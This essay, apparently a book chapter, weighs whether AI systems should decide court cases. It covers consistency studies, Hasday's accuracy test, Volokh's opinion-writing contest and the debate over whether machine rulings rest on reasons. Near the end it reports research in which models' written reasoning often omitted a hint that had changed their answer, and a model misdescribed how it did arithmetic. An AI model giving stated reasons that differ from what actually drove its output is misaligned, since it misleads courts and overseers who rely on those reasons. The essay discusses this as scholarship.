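Courts are supposed to treat like cases alike, but the judges did not. Of the 25 in South Dakota who learned that both parties had lived in Nebraska, 16 would have given Parker $750,000 and nine would have given her $250,000. Their cases differed only in details meant to attract sympathy, so the $500,000 difference depended on which judge received the case.

This complaint doesn't depend on which answer was right. Even if South Dakota law allowed both, Parker could fairly ask why she should get a third of what another judge gave an identical plaintiff. GPT-5 would have given both plaintiffs the same amount. A supporter of replacement can therefore argue that a machine only as accurate as the judges might still be fairer, because the award wouldn't depend on which judge was assigned.

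Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, offer much broader evidence that models' answers vary far less than people's. They compared three LLMs with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments comprising about 50,000 decisions. They consider consistency generally a virtue but also discuss its shortcomings.

Equal treatment also requires a judge to ignore irrelevant differences. Sympathy didn't sway GPT-5, but models ignore such differences less reliably than that result suggests. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models for biases found in people. Impressive credentials swayed the models much less than they sway humans, but the models showed a stronger "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think people have better character because they were wronged.

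### Consistency within a model, between models and over time

In 200 runs, one version of GPT-5 gave the same answer whenever the legally relevant facts were the same. A litigant might also care whether a different model, or the same model six months earlier, would have given that answer.

Suppose 400 people bring identical claims. Half go to a court that uses model A and half to a court that uses model B. The supplier of model B updates it in the summer.

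| | Claims won in spring | Claims won in autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Model B | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

In any one season, each model treats all of its own claimants alike. But in spring the two courts reach opposite results, and model B's claimants do better if they wait. Of the 400 claimants, 300 win, so two picked at random have about a 62.5% chance (0.75² + 0.25²) of having received the same result. The figure would be the same if human judges granted each claim at random three times out of four, so two perfectly consistent models can produce as much inequality as erratic human judges.

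Some earlier models were less consistent than GPT-5 when asked the same question repeatedly. *Silicon Formalism* cites a 2025 experiment in which Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked earlier models which side should win hypothetical disputes. Even with the randomness setting at zero, some models gave unstable answers to as many as half of the questions.

The widest disagreement between models appears in an experiment by two employees of Filevine, which sells legal software. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner describes 158,388 decisions by five models about whether a party should break a contract when it has a better offer and could compensate the other side in full. Every model correctly calculated the price above which breaking the contract would pay, but GPT-5 advised doing so 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, 3.9% of the time. Telling a model to act as the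 client's attorney made Claude Opus 4.1 more willing to recommend breach and Gemini 2.5 Pro less so. Rizner concludes that choosing a model means choosing a philosophy of contract.

That conclusion is reasonable for legal advice, but a judge in a contract case usually rules after a promise has been broken and decides what the person who broke it owes. The 96-point gap does not mean that 96% of judgments would differ. In the choice-of-law case, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached identical results in all 200 runs. Other models disagreed with them more often, scoring from 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro down to 50% for Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1. A court's choice of model probably matters least when the law is clear and the models are strong, and most when the question depends on values.

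Carissa Chen, a doctoral student in economics at Harvard who is also studying law at Yale, put 100 questions about the ordinary meaning of words to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries. According to Harvard Law School's account, the same model could answer the same question differently a few months later. Irrelevant remarks also changed the answers. For example, telling a model that red is the best colour in the world affected whether it called a tomato a vegetable. But the models agreed on clear cases, such as whether a car is a vehicle, and Chen suggests using this agreement to identify questions that have a settled answer.

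Human courts also change their minds, so change over time is not always a fault. But when a higher court overrules a precedent, it announces the change and gives reasons, and lawyers can advise their clients accordingly. An unannounced software update comes with no notice or reasons, so lawyers can't do the same. A court could prevent this by using one frozen version of one model, which would also remove differences between models.

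But freezing a single model would repeat its mistakes in every case. In every run, GPT-4.1 applied the law of the state where the parties had lived, whatever the court, so it got a perfect score in South Dakota and zero in Wyoming. If Wyoming had used it, every plaintiff like Parker would have received equal treatment under the wrong law. However, a mistake this regular is easy to find by testing, and one correction would fix it everywhere, which isn't possible with 61 judges.

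### When the same treatment is not equal treatment

GPT-4.1's consistency did not help those plaintiffs, because the model applied the wrong rule. A machine that consistently applies the right rule can also produce inequality if the rule is unjust. Under Kansas's cap, a plaintiff with $250,000 in pain and suffering recovered all of it, while Parker, with $750,000, recovered only a third, so the most badly injured people lost the most. *Silicon Formalism* reports that 14 state supreme courts have struck down caps on this type of damages, some because the caps denied people equal protection of the law. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap in 2019 for violating the right to a jury trial.

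The judges who avoided the cap in 2017 and 2018 may have been responding to a real injustice, but they did so unequally, helping only the plaintiffs whose judges shared that view. A court that strikes down a cap helps every later plaintiff. Neither case gives a good reason to prefer unpredictable judges to a consistent machine, as long as someone can still change the rule. If machines held that power too, much would depend on whether they could recognise an unjust rule.

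Identical treatment can also be unequal if it ignores a relevant difference. Suppose two people miss a filing deadline by a day, one because he forgot and the other because he was unconscious in hospital. A machine that dismisses both claims is consistent, but it has treated like cases alike only if illness shouldn't count. The principle of treating like cases alike can't settle whether it should, because it doesn't define which differences matter.

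Katz and Zamir's results suggest that LLMs handle such cases differently from people. The models largely ignored justice, in both their decisions and their reasons, when told to follow the law, and they disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by what was just. Humans gave weight to both. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents had little effect, and suggesting that they consider sympathy made them only somewhat less rigid. So whoever wrote the instructions would largely decide whether the person in hospital got a hearing.

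Katz found GPT-4o similarly rigid about contracts, according to Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*. People sometimes give up their rights and share a loss when the other side is in real hardship, but GPT-4o almost never shared losses and treated strict enforcement as correct. Katz proposes judging AI systems on sensitivity as well as consistency, along with accuracy, bias and persuasiveness.

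This objection depends on how well the models perform. The six experiments used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer systems have since overtaken, and the results don't rule out a model that balances law and fairness as people do. Such a model might be less consistent, though, because when it weighs a person's circumstances, small differences between cases can change the result. To an outside observer, this can look much like noise.

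Much of the law asks whether people behaved "reasonably", a standard with no correct numerical answer. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people 25 questions about such standards. About half the people gave the reasonable amount and the rest gave the ideal amount. The models' answers generally tracked the human ones but varied less on most questions. For example, most models said a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a home for repairs. Patel and colleagues note that models sometimes turn a variable standard into a fixed rule in this way.

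The uniform answers also tended to favour the government and companies. The median person thought it reasonable to detain an immigrant for 10 days before deportation, while the median model answer was 90 days. People thought a car manufacturer should spend 15% of its profits on extra safety features, while the models' answer was 5%. The models' answers were modestly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated people.

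Some of this may not be bias. American law sets a 90-day period for removing a person after a final deportation order, so the models may have been recalling a legal figure that most of the public doesn't know. The questions also gave almost no context, and online participants are not judges. Still, the results show that when a standard leaves room for disagreement, a consistent machine gives everyone the same answer, which may suit some groups better than others.

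### Can anyone show that a robot judge is more accurate?

Consistency would matter less if we could measure directly whether machines reach the right result. Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, proposes ways to do so. He begins with baseball, where even critics of automated umpires accept that they call balls and strikes more accurately than people. Of every 100 decisions, let A be the number with a clear answer and B the number without one. Let C be the share of clear decisions that humans get wrong, and D the share that machines get wrong. Hasday argues that everyone can agree that the machine is more accurate if

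A × (C − D) > B.

The left side is the number of mistakes the machine avoids in clear cases. If this exceeds the number of unclear cases, the machine makes fewer mistakes overall, even if it gets every unclear case wrong. Hasday's example has 95 clear pitches, five unclear ones, a human error rate of 8% and a machine error rate of zero. The machine avoids 7.6 mistakes on the clear pitches, which is more than the five it could make on the unclear ones.

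Courts rarely meet this condition because the cases that people pay lawyers to fight tend to be uncertain. If only 60 of 100 cases were clear and the error rates stayed the same, the machine would avoid 4.8 mistakes, far fewer than the 40 unclear cases. Hasday doubts that such a consensus will ever form about judges.

Hasday therefore suggests measuring how often higher courts agree with a decision. His example is the Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews the decisions of American immigration judges using written records. It received nearly 30,000 appeals a year and had at most 23 members, so each had to decide about five every working day. Under Hasday's plan, some members would be machines, and cases would be assigned to humans and machines at random. The group that the federal courts of appeals agreed with more often would be considered more accurate. Since only about a quarter of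 the board's decisions reach those courts, he also describes a new court that would review a random sample. Some human members would stay on so that the comparison could continue.

A machine could well outperform the overworked officials who now decide these cases. In 2005, one federal court of appeals reported that it had reversed the board in whole or in part in 40% of cases over the previous year. Outperforming these officials would be a modest achievement, but the argument from equal performance compares the machine only with the people who currently decide the cases.

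Volokh thinks the law is too uncertain for anyone to measure judges' accuracy. Coan and Surden (2024), in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, argue that language models cannot remove the need for human judgment in constitutional law. Hasday replies that some cases do have clear answers. For example, a person who drives an ordinary car through a park that bans vehicles has broken the rule. He adds that his test does not require knowing the right answer in the other cases, because if machines handle open questions badly, senior judges will disagree with them more often and the machines will score worse.

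The second reply holds only if agreement with senior judges is the same as accuracy, and Parker's case shows how the two can differ. If the reviewing judges decided it as the 61 federal judges did, GPT-5, which followed the law as the design defined it, would agree with them 52% of the time. A machine that ignored the law and always chose Nebraska would agree with them 69% of the time, so it would be more accurate than GPT-5 by Hasday's measure.

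Hasday could answer that appeal judges have more time and colleagues to consult, so they would not often forget where the parties lived and when. He also points out that a legal system treats its highest court's decisions as correct whatever their merits. This fairly describes how courts work, so his test is useful for deciding whether machines can do a lower court's job. But a machine would do better on the test if it shared whatever biases the reviewing judges have in common.

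His other route, a machine that predicts how every qualified judge would decide a case and then follows the majority, has a similar weakness. A theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, supports following the majority. If 61 judges each have a 60% chance of being right and decide independently, their majority will be right about 94% of the time. The outcome would also no longer depend on which judge hears the case. But when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority is even more likely to be wrong. In South Dakota, when the parties had lived in Kansas, 17 of 23 judges chose Nebraska. If the design's definition of the law was correct, a machine that followed the majority would have been wrong every time.

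As a fallback, Hasday proposes letting human judges decide first and the losing side appeal to a machine. Anyone who appealed and lost would pay a penalty, so people would appeal only clear mistakes. Human judges would keep the final say in close cases, where the evidence for machines is weakest.

Hasday would let machines decide the uncertain cases too. If society wanted some variety in the results, he suggests, programmers could build it in. In baseball, an automated umpire could call a disputed type of pitch a strike 60% of the time. A court that did this would deliberately award $750,000 to some plaintiffs and $250,000 to others. Posner would leave evenly balanced cases to people. According to the University of Chicago Law School's account of his lecture, he asked for a person to toss the coin "so we can argue about it". A human coin toss is no fairer to Parker than a programmed one,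 so Posner's preference must rest on the value of having someone to argue with.

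## A machine that writes more persuasive opinions than judges

Hasday would score a machine by how often senior judges agree with its results. In 2019, Volokh proposed testing instead whether its written opinions persuade expert readers. He offered this as a thought experiment because AI legal analysis was then in its infancy, and he conceded that programs might never write a persuasive legal argument of any complexity.

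### The contest

Volokh named his contest after John Henry, the railway worker of American folk song who raced a steam drill. Ten average judges and a program decide the same ten cases, and each writes an opinion. Ten experts, perhaps retired judges, read the opinions without knowing who wrote which. The program passes if it persuades them at least as often as the average judge. It doesn't have to beat the best judge, because no court system could fill every post with people that good. A program meant for the Supreme Court would have to match experienced appellate judges, since they are the usual candidates for that court.

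An opinion counts as persuasive here only if it leaves an evaluator believing that the ruling is right. Lawyers often call an argument persuasive without changing their minds, and that kind of praise doesn't count. Volokh chose persuasion over correctness because experts disagree about what is correct, and even a single expert may think several results defensible. Each evaluator applies their own standard, so a formalist and a realist can sit on the same panel. This avoids the difficulty Posner and Saran had when they looked for an objective standard. Questions of fact need a separate contest, in which the contestants see recorded testimony from cases where the organisers already know the truth.

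The route from the contest to the bench has five steps.

1. A company builds a program whose legal briefs persuade at least as well as those of human lawyers.
2. A court adapts the program to draft opinions for a judge, who tells it which side should win.
3. The program begins to propose the result as well. It drafts an opinion for every possible outcome and puts forward the one most likely to persuade.
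4. Judges find that they almost never need to change its drafts, and its opinions persuade a panel at least as often as judges' opinions do.
5. The law gives its rulings binding force.

To propose a result as well as draft an opinion, the program needs only one more component, which Volokh writes as a formula. Let R be the set of results open to the court, M(r) the most persuasive opinion the program can write for a result r, and P(o) the persuasiveness of an opinion o. The program chooses the r in R for which P(M(r)) is highest. In the tenant's dispute over her deposit, it would write the best opinion it could for each side, estimate how many expert readers each would convince, and rule for the side with the higher number.

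Volokh compares the last step to a law firm promoting an associate to partner. The partners stop checking each piece of the associate's work and rely on a single overall judgment that the work is good enough. He argues that an evaluator who kept finding the program's rulings correct could not sensibly say the program was "still bad at judging".

### What winning would prove

A program that chooses results by this formula may choose badly if it writes well enough. Suppose that eight of ten evaluators would side with the tenant after reading only the papers. The program's opinion for the tenant would persuade those eight, but its opinion for the landlord is so skilful that, read alone, it would persuade nine. The program would therefore rule for the landlord. A human judge who wrote a dull opinion for the tenant would persuade eight evaluators and lose the contest, although most of the panel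 agreed with that judge before reading any opinion.

Volokh anticipates the worry that persuasion can be manipulation. His evaluators would be retired judges with decades of practice resisting skilled advocates, and he asks what more anyone could want from an opinion than for them to accept its reasoning. They would also read any opinions the human contestants wrote for the other side.

That helps, but an average judge's opinion does little to offset brilliant advocacy. A better contest would have the program write the best opinion it could for each side and show evaluators both. If they still agreed on the result, that would be evidence about the merits. If they split, or followed whichever opinion they had read last, the original contest would have measured little more than writing ability. Human judges can also write better than lawyers, but they don't normally decide who should win by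 working out which result would be easier to argue for.

So winning the contest would show that the program's opinions satisfy experts on the test cases, but not that the program is right when the panel shares a mistake. Volokh concedes this for rulings that depend on predicting a new rule's effects, because the evaluators' own predictions are unreliable.

### Following rules without meaning to

Volokh's first principle is to judge the output and ignore the method. If a computer diagnoses illnesses reliably, patients should use it, whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. He applies the same principle to an objection from the legal scholars Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen. They argue that judging means following rules, and that following a rule requires commitment to it and participation in the social life that gives it its point, as well as the right behavior. In their view, a machine lacks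 both the commitment and the participation because it has no childhood or community.

Volokh answers with two imaginary judges. Programmers give Judge Hal the rules of law and instructions for reconciling them when they conflict. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them with an algorithm that compares each one with the binding precedents. Only Hal follows rules in anything like the usual sense. But if Robby's opinions persuaded the panel more often, and the panel expected opinions to be consistent with the law, Volokh would appoint Robby. If Hal won, he would appoint Hal for the quality of his opinions, not for how he produced them. Volokh likewise argues that a judge's oath of office and sense of honour are valuable because they tend to produce fair rulings, so a machine that produces fair rulings without them lacks nothing that litigants need.

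This answers some of the objection. A machine that misunderstands a rule will sooner or later misapply it, and better performance would fix that. The remaining objection is that a machine could apply every rule perfectly and still not understand any of them. Volokh can fairly ask what a litigant would lose by having such a machine decide the case.

### Sincerity, compassion and mercy

A judge's opinion usually reads as an account of why the judge ruled that way. Volokh deliberately asks a machine only for reasons that support its decision, and he accepts that they may have nothing to do with how the program reached it. A neural network, which learns by adjusting a very large set of numerical connections, might be able to explain its decision only as a series of calculations that mean nothing to a reader.

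Volokh thinks human judges are similar in this respect. People often can't say with confidence why they believed one witness and not another. They react first, then offer an explanation they hope will persuade. We condemn a judge who rules a certain way to win re-election and gives other reasons in public. But a machine has no career to advance, and in Volokh's view it has no real opinions to conceal, so it can be neither sincere nor insincere.

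Volokh begins his discussion of compassion with a Russian song, "The Lawyer's Waltz", which Yuliy Kim wrote in 1968 in honour of two lawyers who had defended Soviet critics of the invasion of Czechoslovakia. The singer reproaches the judges for failing to understand people like themselves, and at one point speaks scornfully of "machines". Volokh uses the song to show that many people want to be heard by somebody who shares their human nature. But the song is awkward evidence that human judges are better, because the judges in it were human and this didn't help the defendants.

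He replies that people need compassionate judgments more than they need compassionate judges. Evaluators in the contest can look for whatever they value. If they think a good ruling shows mercy, they can vote for the most merciful opinions, and a program might win that vote too.

This is convincing for the length of a prison sentence. A prisoner released six months early has those six months whether a person or a machine made the decision. It is less convincing where compassion matters as an attitude. A widow may feel cheated when she learns that a program wrote her letter of condolence, even if the words are exactly right. Some defendants may likewise want recognition from another person in court, while others only want to go home. A strict human judge provides neither the recognition nor the release.

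### The Martian and the syntax monster

Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts Volokh's most optimistic assumption, that a machine's opinions might become indistinguishable from a good judge's, but argues that courts should still refuse to use them. He starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that one can predict the same behaviour in different ways. An astrologer tries to predict a person's future from the date and hour of birth, which probably works no better than chance. In a universe where physical laws fix everything, a physicist who knew the position of every particle could predict that future perfectly. Dennett imagined Martians with this ability. They see clouds of particles where people see brokers and buildings, yet they can predict the Dow Jones index's closing value days ahead.

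Ebrahimi Afrouzi also imagines a "syntax monster," a creature that predicts texts from other texts. It has studied the arrangement of characters in a vast body of writing, including each author's habits and each document's purpose. It lives in a universe where such patterns determine everything anyone will write. Given the parties' briefs, it can work out every word the judge would have written.

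Suppose people in both universes now let these creatures run their courts. The Martian calculates which ink marks the court's printer would have made if a human had presided, and issues those. The syntax monster does the same with characters. Both produce the opinion the good judge would have written, including the reasons. But when Tom asks why he must pay Chris, the Martian can truthfully mention only particles and forces, and the monster can mention only patterns of letters.

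A human judge could also give this kind of answer. She might say she ruled against Tom because she had missed lunch, which some social scientists think makes judges harsher. Ebrahimi Afrouzi writes that if this were her whole explanation, Tom could reasonably leave with a chuckle and pay nothing.

Some jobs don't require an answer to Tom's kind of question. The monster could replace an economist who makes daily market forecasts, because his forecasts also rest on correlations. A newspaper could print the monster's version of a critic's review, since readers don't expect a review to bind anyone. But a court orders somebody to do something, and that person is entitled to ask for a justification.

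### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument runs:

1. In any desirable legal system, judges must reach their rulings on a basis that includes something normative, such as a rule, a precedent or a value.
2. AI systems of the present general kind, however much they improve, reach their outputs only through correlations and perhaps causal inferences.
3. A correlation or a cause is not normative, because it doesn't even attempt to justify what the court orders.
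4. So the basis of an AI's ruling contains nothing normative.
5. Attaching a text that justifies the ruling does not change the basis on which the system reached it.
6. So an AI's rulings fail the requirement, even if they match a good judge's word for word.

The third premise depends on the difference between citing a correlation and citing a reason. If tenants whose papers contain the words "ordinary wear" have won nine times out of ten, that is good evidence of how the next such tenant will do, but it doesn't give her landlord a reason to return the money. A reason would be that the statute lets him keep money only for damage beyond ordinary wear, and the carpet was already worn out. He can argue with that by showing that the carpet was new or that the statute means something else. With the correlation, he can only check whether someone counted the cases correctly.

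The first premise is easy to satisfy. The reasons don't have to be good or succeed in justifying the order. A judge who applies a rule mechanically, without considering whether it is fair, satisfies the premise, because "there is a rule that requires this" is an attempt at justification. Ebrahimi Afrouzi even allows that a tyrant's whim would count. He keeps the requirement this weak so that nobody can accuse him of holding machines to a standard that people don't meet.

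Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks that a legal system could decide cases by the arrangement of the planets, though it would be a bad one. Others make the stronger claim that law without reasons would not be law. Thomas Aquinas defined law as an ordinance of reason, and Jeremy Christiansen, a natural-law scholar, has doubted the validity of statutes made by an AI without consulting any person. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren reply to Christiansen in *AI and The Ordinance of Reason*. Ebrahimi Afrouzi does not need to settle that dispute, because he asks only what kind of courts people should want.

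Ebrahimi Afrouzi also concedes more about machines than many critics would. John Searle's "Chinese room" argument holds that a computer doesn't understand language. In it, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room, follows written instructions for matching characters, and sends out fluent replies without understanding them. Ebrahimi Afrouzi says his own argument doesn't need Searle's conclusion. Machines might understand every word and be conscious, and engineers might be able to explain exactly how they work, but Tom would still have no answer if the machines reached their rulings through correlations.

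### Why a good opinion would not be enough

Volokh could say that Tom does have an answer, because the opinion contains one. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that supporting reasons are probably necessary for a valid ruling but not sufficient. If a court reached a ruling by studying the planets, an onlooker could write a justification for it, but the court would still have decided on the basis of the planets. The same is true if the court's own software writes the justification.

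His further argument concerns cases where the law supports several results, or none very well. Nothing in the legal materials makes one result right there. If a result is right, that is partly because it came from a procedure people could defend before they knew who would win. Deciding by reasons has such a defence, while deciding by patterns of letters and adding reasons later has a worse one or none.

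This is a better argument than the one about planets, because it explains what the inner process contributes that the text can't. But accuracy, consistency and low cost can also help defend a procedure in advance, and Volokh would list all three. Ebrahimi Afrouzi needs to show that deciding by reasons is necessary for a procedure to be acceptable, but his argument supports only the weaker claim that it is a considerable advantage.

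He thinks human review would not fix the plan. If a judge considered each case afresh and sincerely adopted the machine's result, the ruling would have a proper basis, but the machine's ruling would be redundant. Reviewing only appealed cases would save little work, because every losing party would have the same ground of appeal. An overworked reviewer would also be tempted to read the machine's polished opinion and approve it.

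### Do human judges meet the standard?

Requiring judges to decide for reasons favours human judges only if they meet that requirement. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) examines a group of objections to AI judges, including Ebrahimi Afrouzi's, and argues that human judges fail the requirement even when they behave well. Cox distinguishes operative reasons, which produced the decision, from justificatory reasons, which are offered in its support. An explanation is "aligned" when the two match. Critics of AI judges want aligned explanations, but a conscientious human judge often can't give one.

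The example is a lawsuit called *Primo v. Turner*. A driverless car with nobody inside is heading out of control towards a crowded junction. Turner, a security researcher, hacks into it and forces it to the right, where she knows it will hit Primo, a cyclist. Primo sues. Turner pleads public necessity, a defence for people who cause harm to prevent a greater harm to the public. On the conventional view, the defence is complete and Turner wins. On another view, it doesn't cover someone who uses a person merely as a means of saving others, and Primo wins.

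The judge, Hugh Mann, is exactly undecided between the two views, so each ruling has an even chance of being correct and neither legal theory can by itself explain the one he picks. Cox stipulates that on either view it would be a serious wrong to find for the wrong party or to give the wrong reasons. If the first view is right, the proper reason for ruling for Turner is that necessity is a complete defence. If the second is right, the proper reason for ruling for Primo is that the defence doesn't extend that far. "I could not decide between them" is not the proper reason on either view. A judge who wants to act correctly will therefore leave his doubt out of his published opinion and present one theory as the law.

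As Cox acknowledges, judges are rarely perfectly undecided. But they often have lesser doubts, which they seldom publish. The judges in the war-crimes experiment never mentioned the defendant's character in their opinions, which may be a less innocent example of the same gap between what judges think and what they write.

Cox's argument is effective against anyone who wants judges' opinions to reveal what moved them. It is weaker against Ebrahimi Afrouzi because his standard is lower. Judge Mann conceals part of his thinking, but all of it concerns what the law requires and what would be wrong. Even a judge who freed a defendant out of sympathy could say "he was sorry" and mean it as a justification, although a bad one. Both judges base their decisions at least partly on something normative, which is all the first premise requires.

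Juries are harder for Ebrahimi Afrouzi to deal with, because a jury gives no reasons and its members may have voted the same way for different reasons. He calls this objection powerful and sketches some replies. One is that juries decide questions of fact, for which correlations may be good enough, although this reply would also allow AI jurors. Another is that it may be enough for each juror to have had some reason for their vote, even if the verdict as a whole has none. He isn't sure that any of these replies works, and says he may have to limit the argument to trials without a jury.

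Cox also criticises the other side, who say that people are entitled only to the better decision, whether it comes from a human or a machine. This view assumes that someone knows what "better" means. When designers don't know, they tend to choose an objective and build it in, which can ignore how much is at stake if they chose wrongly. Suppose a designer is 60% confident in a theory on which ruling for the plaintiff is slightly better, and 40% confident in one on which it is a grave injustice. A machine designed to follow the more likely theory will always rule for the plaintiff. But if wrongly ruling for the defendant does 1 unit of harm and wrongly ruling for the plaintiff does 100, the expected harm of ruling for the plaintiff is 40 (0.4 × 100), compared with 0.6 (0.6 × 1) for ruling for the defendant.

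Volokh's contest avoids part of this criticism because evaluators apply their own standards. But the program's objective is still to persuade a particular panel, and a confident opinion may persuade more people than one that properly accounts for doubt.

### Reasons that did not cause the ruling

The fifth premise says that a justification added later can't repair a ruling that had no proper basis. American law is divided on this. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court restated the rule that an appeals court must uphold a correct decision even if the lower court relied on the wrong ground. But it refused to apply that rule to a government agency's discretionary decision, which a court can uphold only on the grounds the agency gave.

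The distinction is sensible. When the law allows only one result, the first judge's reasoning matters little, because any sound argument would have led to that result. When the law leaves a choice, the legislature has entrusted it to a particular decision-maker, and a reviewer who invents a better reason is making a different choice in that decision-maker's name. If this is right, Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument is stronger where a judge has discretion than where the legal answer is clear, but Premise 1 doesn't distinguish between the two.

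Bribery seems to support him. If a judge took a bribe from the party who deserved to win anyway and then wrote a flawless opinion, almost everyone would want a new trial. This suggests that good reasons can't justify a ruling that had a bad cause. But part of the problem is that this judge would have ruled the other way if the other side had paid. The syntax monster, by hypothesis, rules as a good judge would in every case, so it would change its ruling whenever a change in the facts or the law would change hers. Tom can be sure that he would have won if he had deserved to. A litigant before a bribed judge can't be sure of that, and neither can many litigants before honest judges.

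Nobody considered Tom's case and concluded that he ought to pay. The monster only reports what a judge would have concluded. People who find that troubling have a real objection to the monster, close to Meliniotis's objection about having a responsible person stand behind the result.

### Could a machine respond to reasons?

The thought experiment can't establish the second premise, because Ebrahimi Afrouzi acknowledges that he is only supposing that the Martian and the monster decide solely by particles and patterns. To argue that actual AI systems resemble them, he relies on a general description of the technology. He argues that all such systems predict future events from their correlation with past ones, and that when people say an AI decides a case, they mean it predicts which outcome humans would regard as correct.

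Ebrahimi Afrouzi's example is software that removes hateful posts from social media. Researchers trained one version on people's judgments about whether posts contained hate speech, and another on their judgments about whether posts broke a rule against hate speech. The second version was better at predicting people's decisions about rule-breaking, because people are less likely to say that a post broke the rule than that it contains hate speech. In his view, AI improves by making more accurate predictions from better data, but they are still predictions.

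That describes content filters well, but it is a less complete description of reasoning models, which are LLMs that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train these models partly by rewarding correct solutions to math and programming problems, whether or not a person would have written the same thing. "Predicting what humans would say" therefore no longer covers everything their training rewards, though this doesn't prove that the models respond to reasons.

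Ebrahimi Afrouzi also needs to rule out the possibility that a correlational system can respond to reasons, just as brains do with chemistry. When critics point out that human judgment also rests on processes that justify nothing, he answers that they have confused two levels. Neurons correspond to a computer's circuits, and normative reasoning happens at a higher level, in conscious thought. A defender of machines can use the same distinction. Perhaps a model's calculations are also a lower level, and together they amount to applying a legal rule. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that algorithms are reducible to the activity of their circuits, whereas mental life is widely thought not to be reducible to brain activity. But that is a substantial claim about minds, and it seems to conflict with his statement that his argument assumes nothing about how brains work.

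GPT-5 changed its choice-of-law rulings whenever the legally relevant facts changed, and sympathy did not affect them. A judge who responded to reasons would rule this way, but so would the syntax monster, so behaviour alone does not settle whether GPT-5 responds to reasons.

A model's written reasoning can be misleading, even though it looks like better evidence. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models' reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, but a court could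 run the same test on any model it planned to use. It could add an irrelevant remark to the case papers and, if the ruling changed, check whether the model's reasons mentioned the remark.

Researchers can also examine the computation inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, another 2025 paper from Anthropic, Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model first formed an internal representation of Texas and used it to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced that representation with one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, which showed that the answer depended on the intermediate step. The same model added 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the sum along one path and working out the last digit along another. But when asked how it had done this, it described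 the method taught in school, carrying the 1.

Researchers could try a legal version of the Texas experiment. They would look for a model's representation of Wyoming's rule, that the law of the place of the accident applies, and replace it with a representation of a different rule. If the rulings changed as the new rule required, the model's representation of the rule would be among the causes of its rulings. If the rulings stayed the same and followed some feature of the wording, the model would look much more like the monster.

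Ebrahimi Afrouzi might answer that the first result would reveal only a more elaborate correlation. But if he would say the same about any result, his second premise becomes a claim about what counts as deciding for a reason, rather than a claim about technology that evidence could support or undermine. He would then have to explain why a rule represented in a judge's brain qualifies and one represented in a model does not. If he accepts that the experiment could count against him, his objection depends on facts about particular systems, and a future system might escape it while being just as accurate as one that does not.

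### What each side has to give up

Volokh has to accept that success in his contest would be no evidence of why a program ruled as it did. This is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one because, as Cox observes, people use the reasons for one decision as guidance about the next. If a program's stated reasons are not the ones it acts on, a tenant whose case matches a published opinion on every point it mentions may still lose because of a difference the opinion left out. A panel that reads opinions one at a time won't notice this. Detecting it takes a different kind of test, such as Volokh's proposal to give a program pairs of cases that differ only in a witness's race or sex. If human opinions are no better as guidance, as Cox suggests, that is a reason to test judges too, although a judge can't be made to forget the first case in a pair before hearing the second.

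Ebrahimi Afrouzi has to accept that his standard measures very little of what people want from a court, since a tyrant's whim meets it and a perfectly accurate machine doesn't. Someone who would prefer the machine is not confused about justice, so the lack of a rationale can't always be decisive. He comes close to saying this when he discusses overloaded courts. He argues that the delays result from political decisions to underfund the courts, so the choice between backlogs and AI judges is a false one. For him, the hard question is "the price we are willing to put on normative rationales", which implies that a large enough benefit could outweigh them.

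### Small claims and prison sentences

Starting with small claims limits the harm an AI judge's mistakes can do, but it doesn't answer Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection, which isn't about mistakes. Tom, who owes ten shillings, is as entitled to a reason for the ruling as a defendant facing ten years in prison. Going without a reason is worse when the loss is larger, but the fault in the ruling is the same.

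Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts the consequence. He notes that judges in many jurisdictions already copy payment orders from a software system into their judgments, and he thinks lawyers have every reason to challenge these orders. Yet some automated orders should meet his own standard, including those that apply the English rule committee's formula for instalments. A debtor who asks why she must pay that amount can be told that a rule requires it, and the formula gives the amount without relying on correlations. The objection applies to software that learned from past orders how much she should pay.

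He also makes an exception for devices such as traffic lights and breathalysers. A traffic light demands nothing, because the law requires drivers to stop when the light is red. A legislature might try to stretch this exception by passing a law that requires a landlord to return the deposit whenever the court's system scores the tenant's claim above zero. The law would then make the demand, and the system would only supply a number. But a breathalyser measures the alcohol in a driver's breath, which exists apart from any legal judgment, while the score would settle who ought to have the money. If the statute's wording were enough to solve the problem, a legislature could exempt any AI judge in the same way.

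If the argument covers only trials without a jury, it has an odd result. It would protect Tom, whose small debt case goes before a judge sitting alone, but it would not protect a murder defendant from a verdict by AI jurors. In the murder case, it would apply only when the judge passed sentence.

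## AI mediators and arbitrators: disputes in which the parties consent

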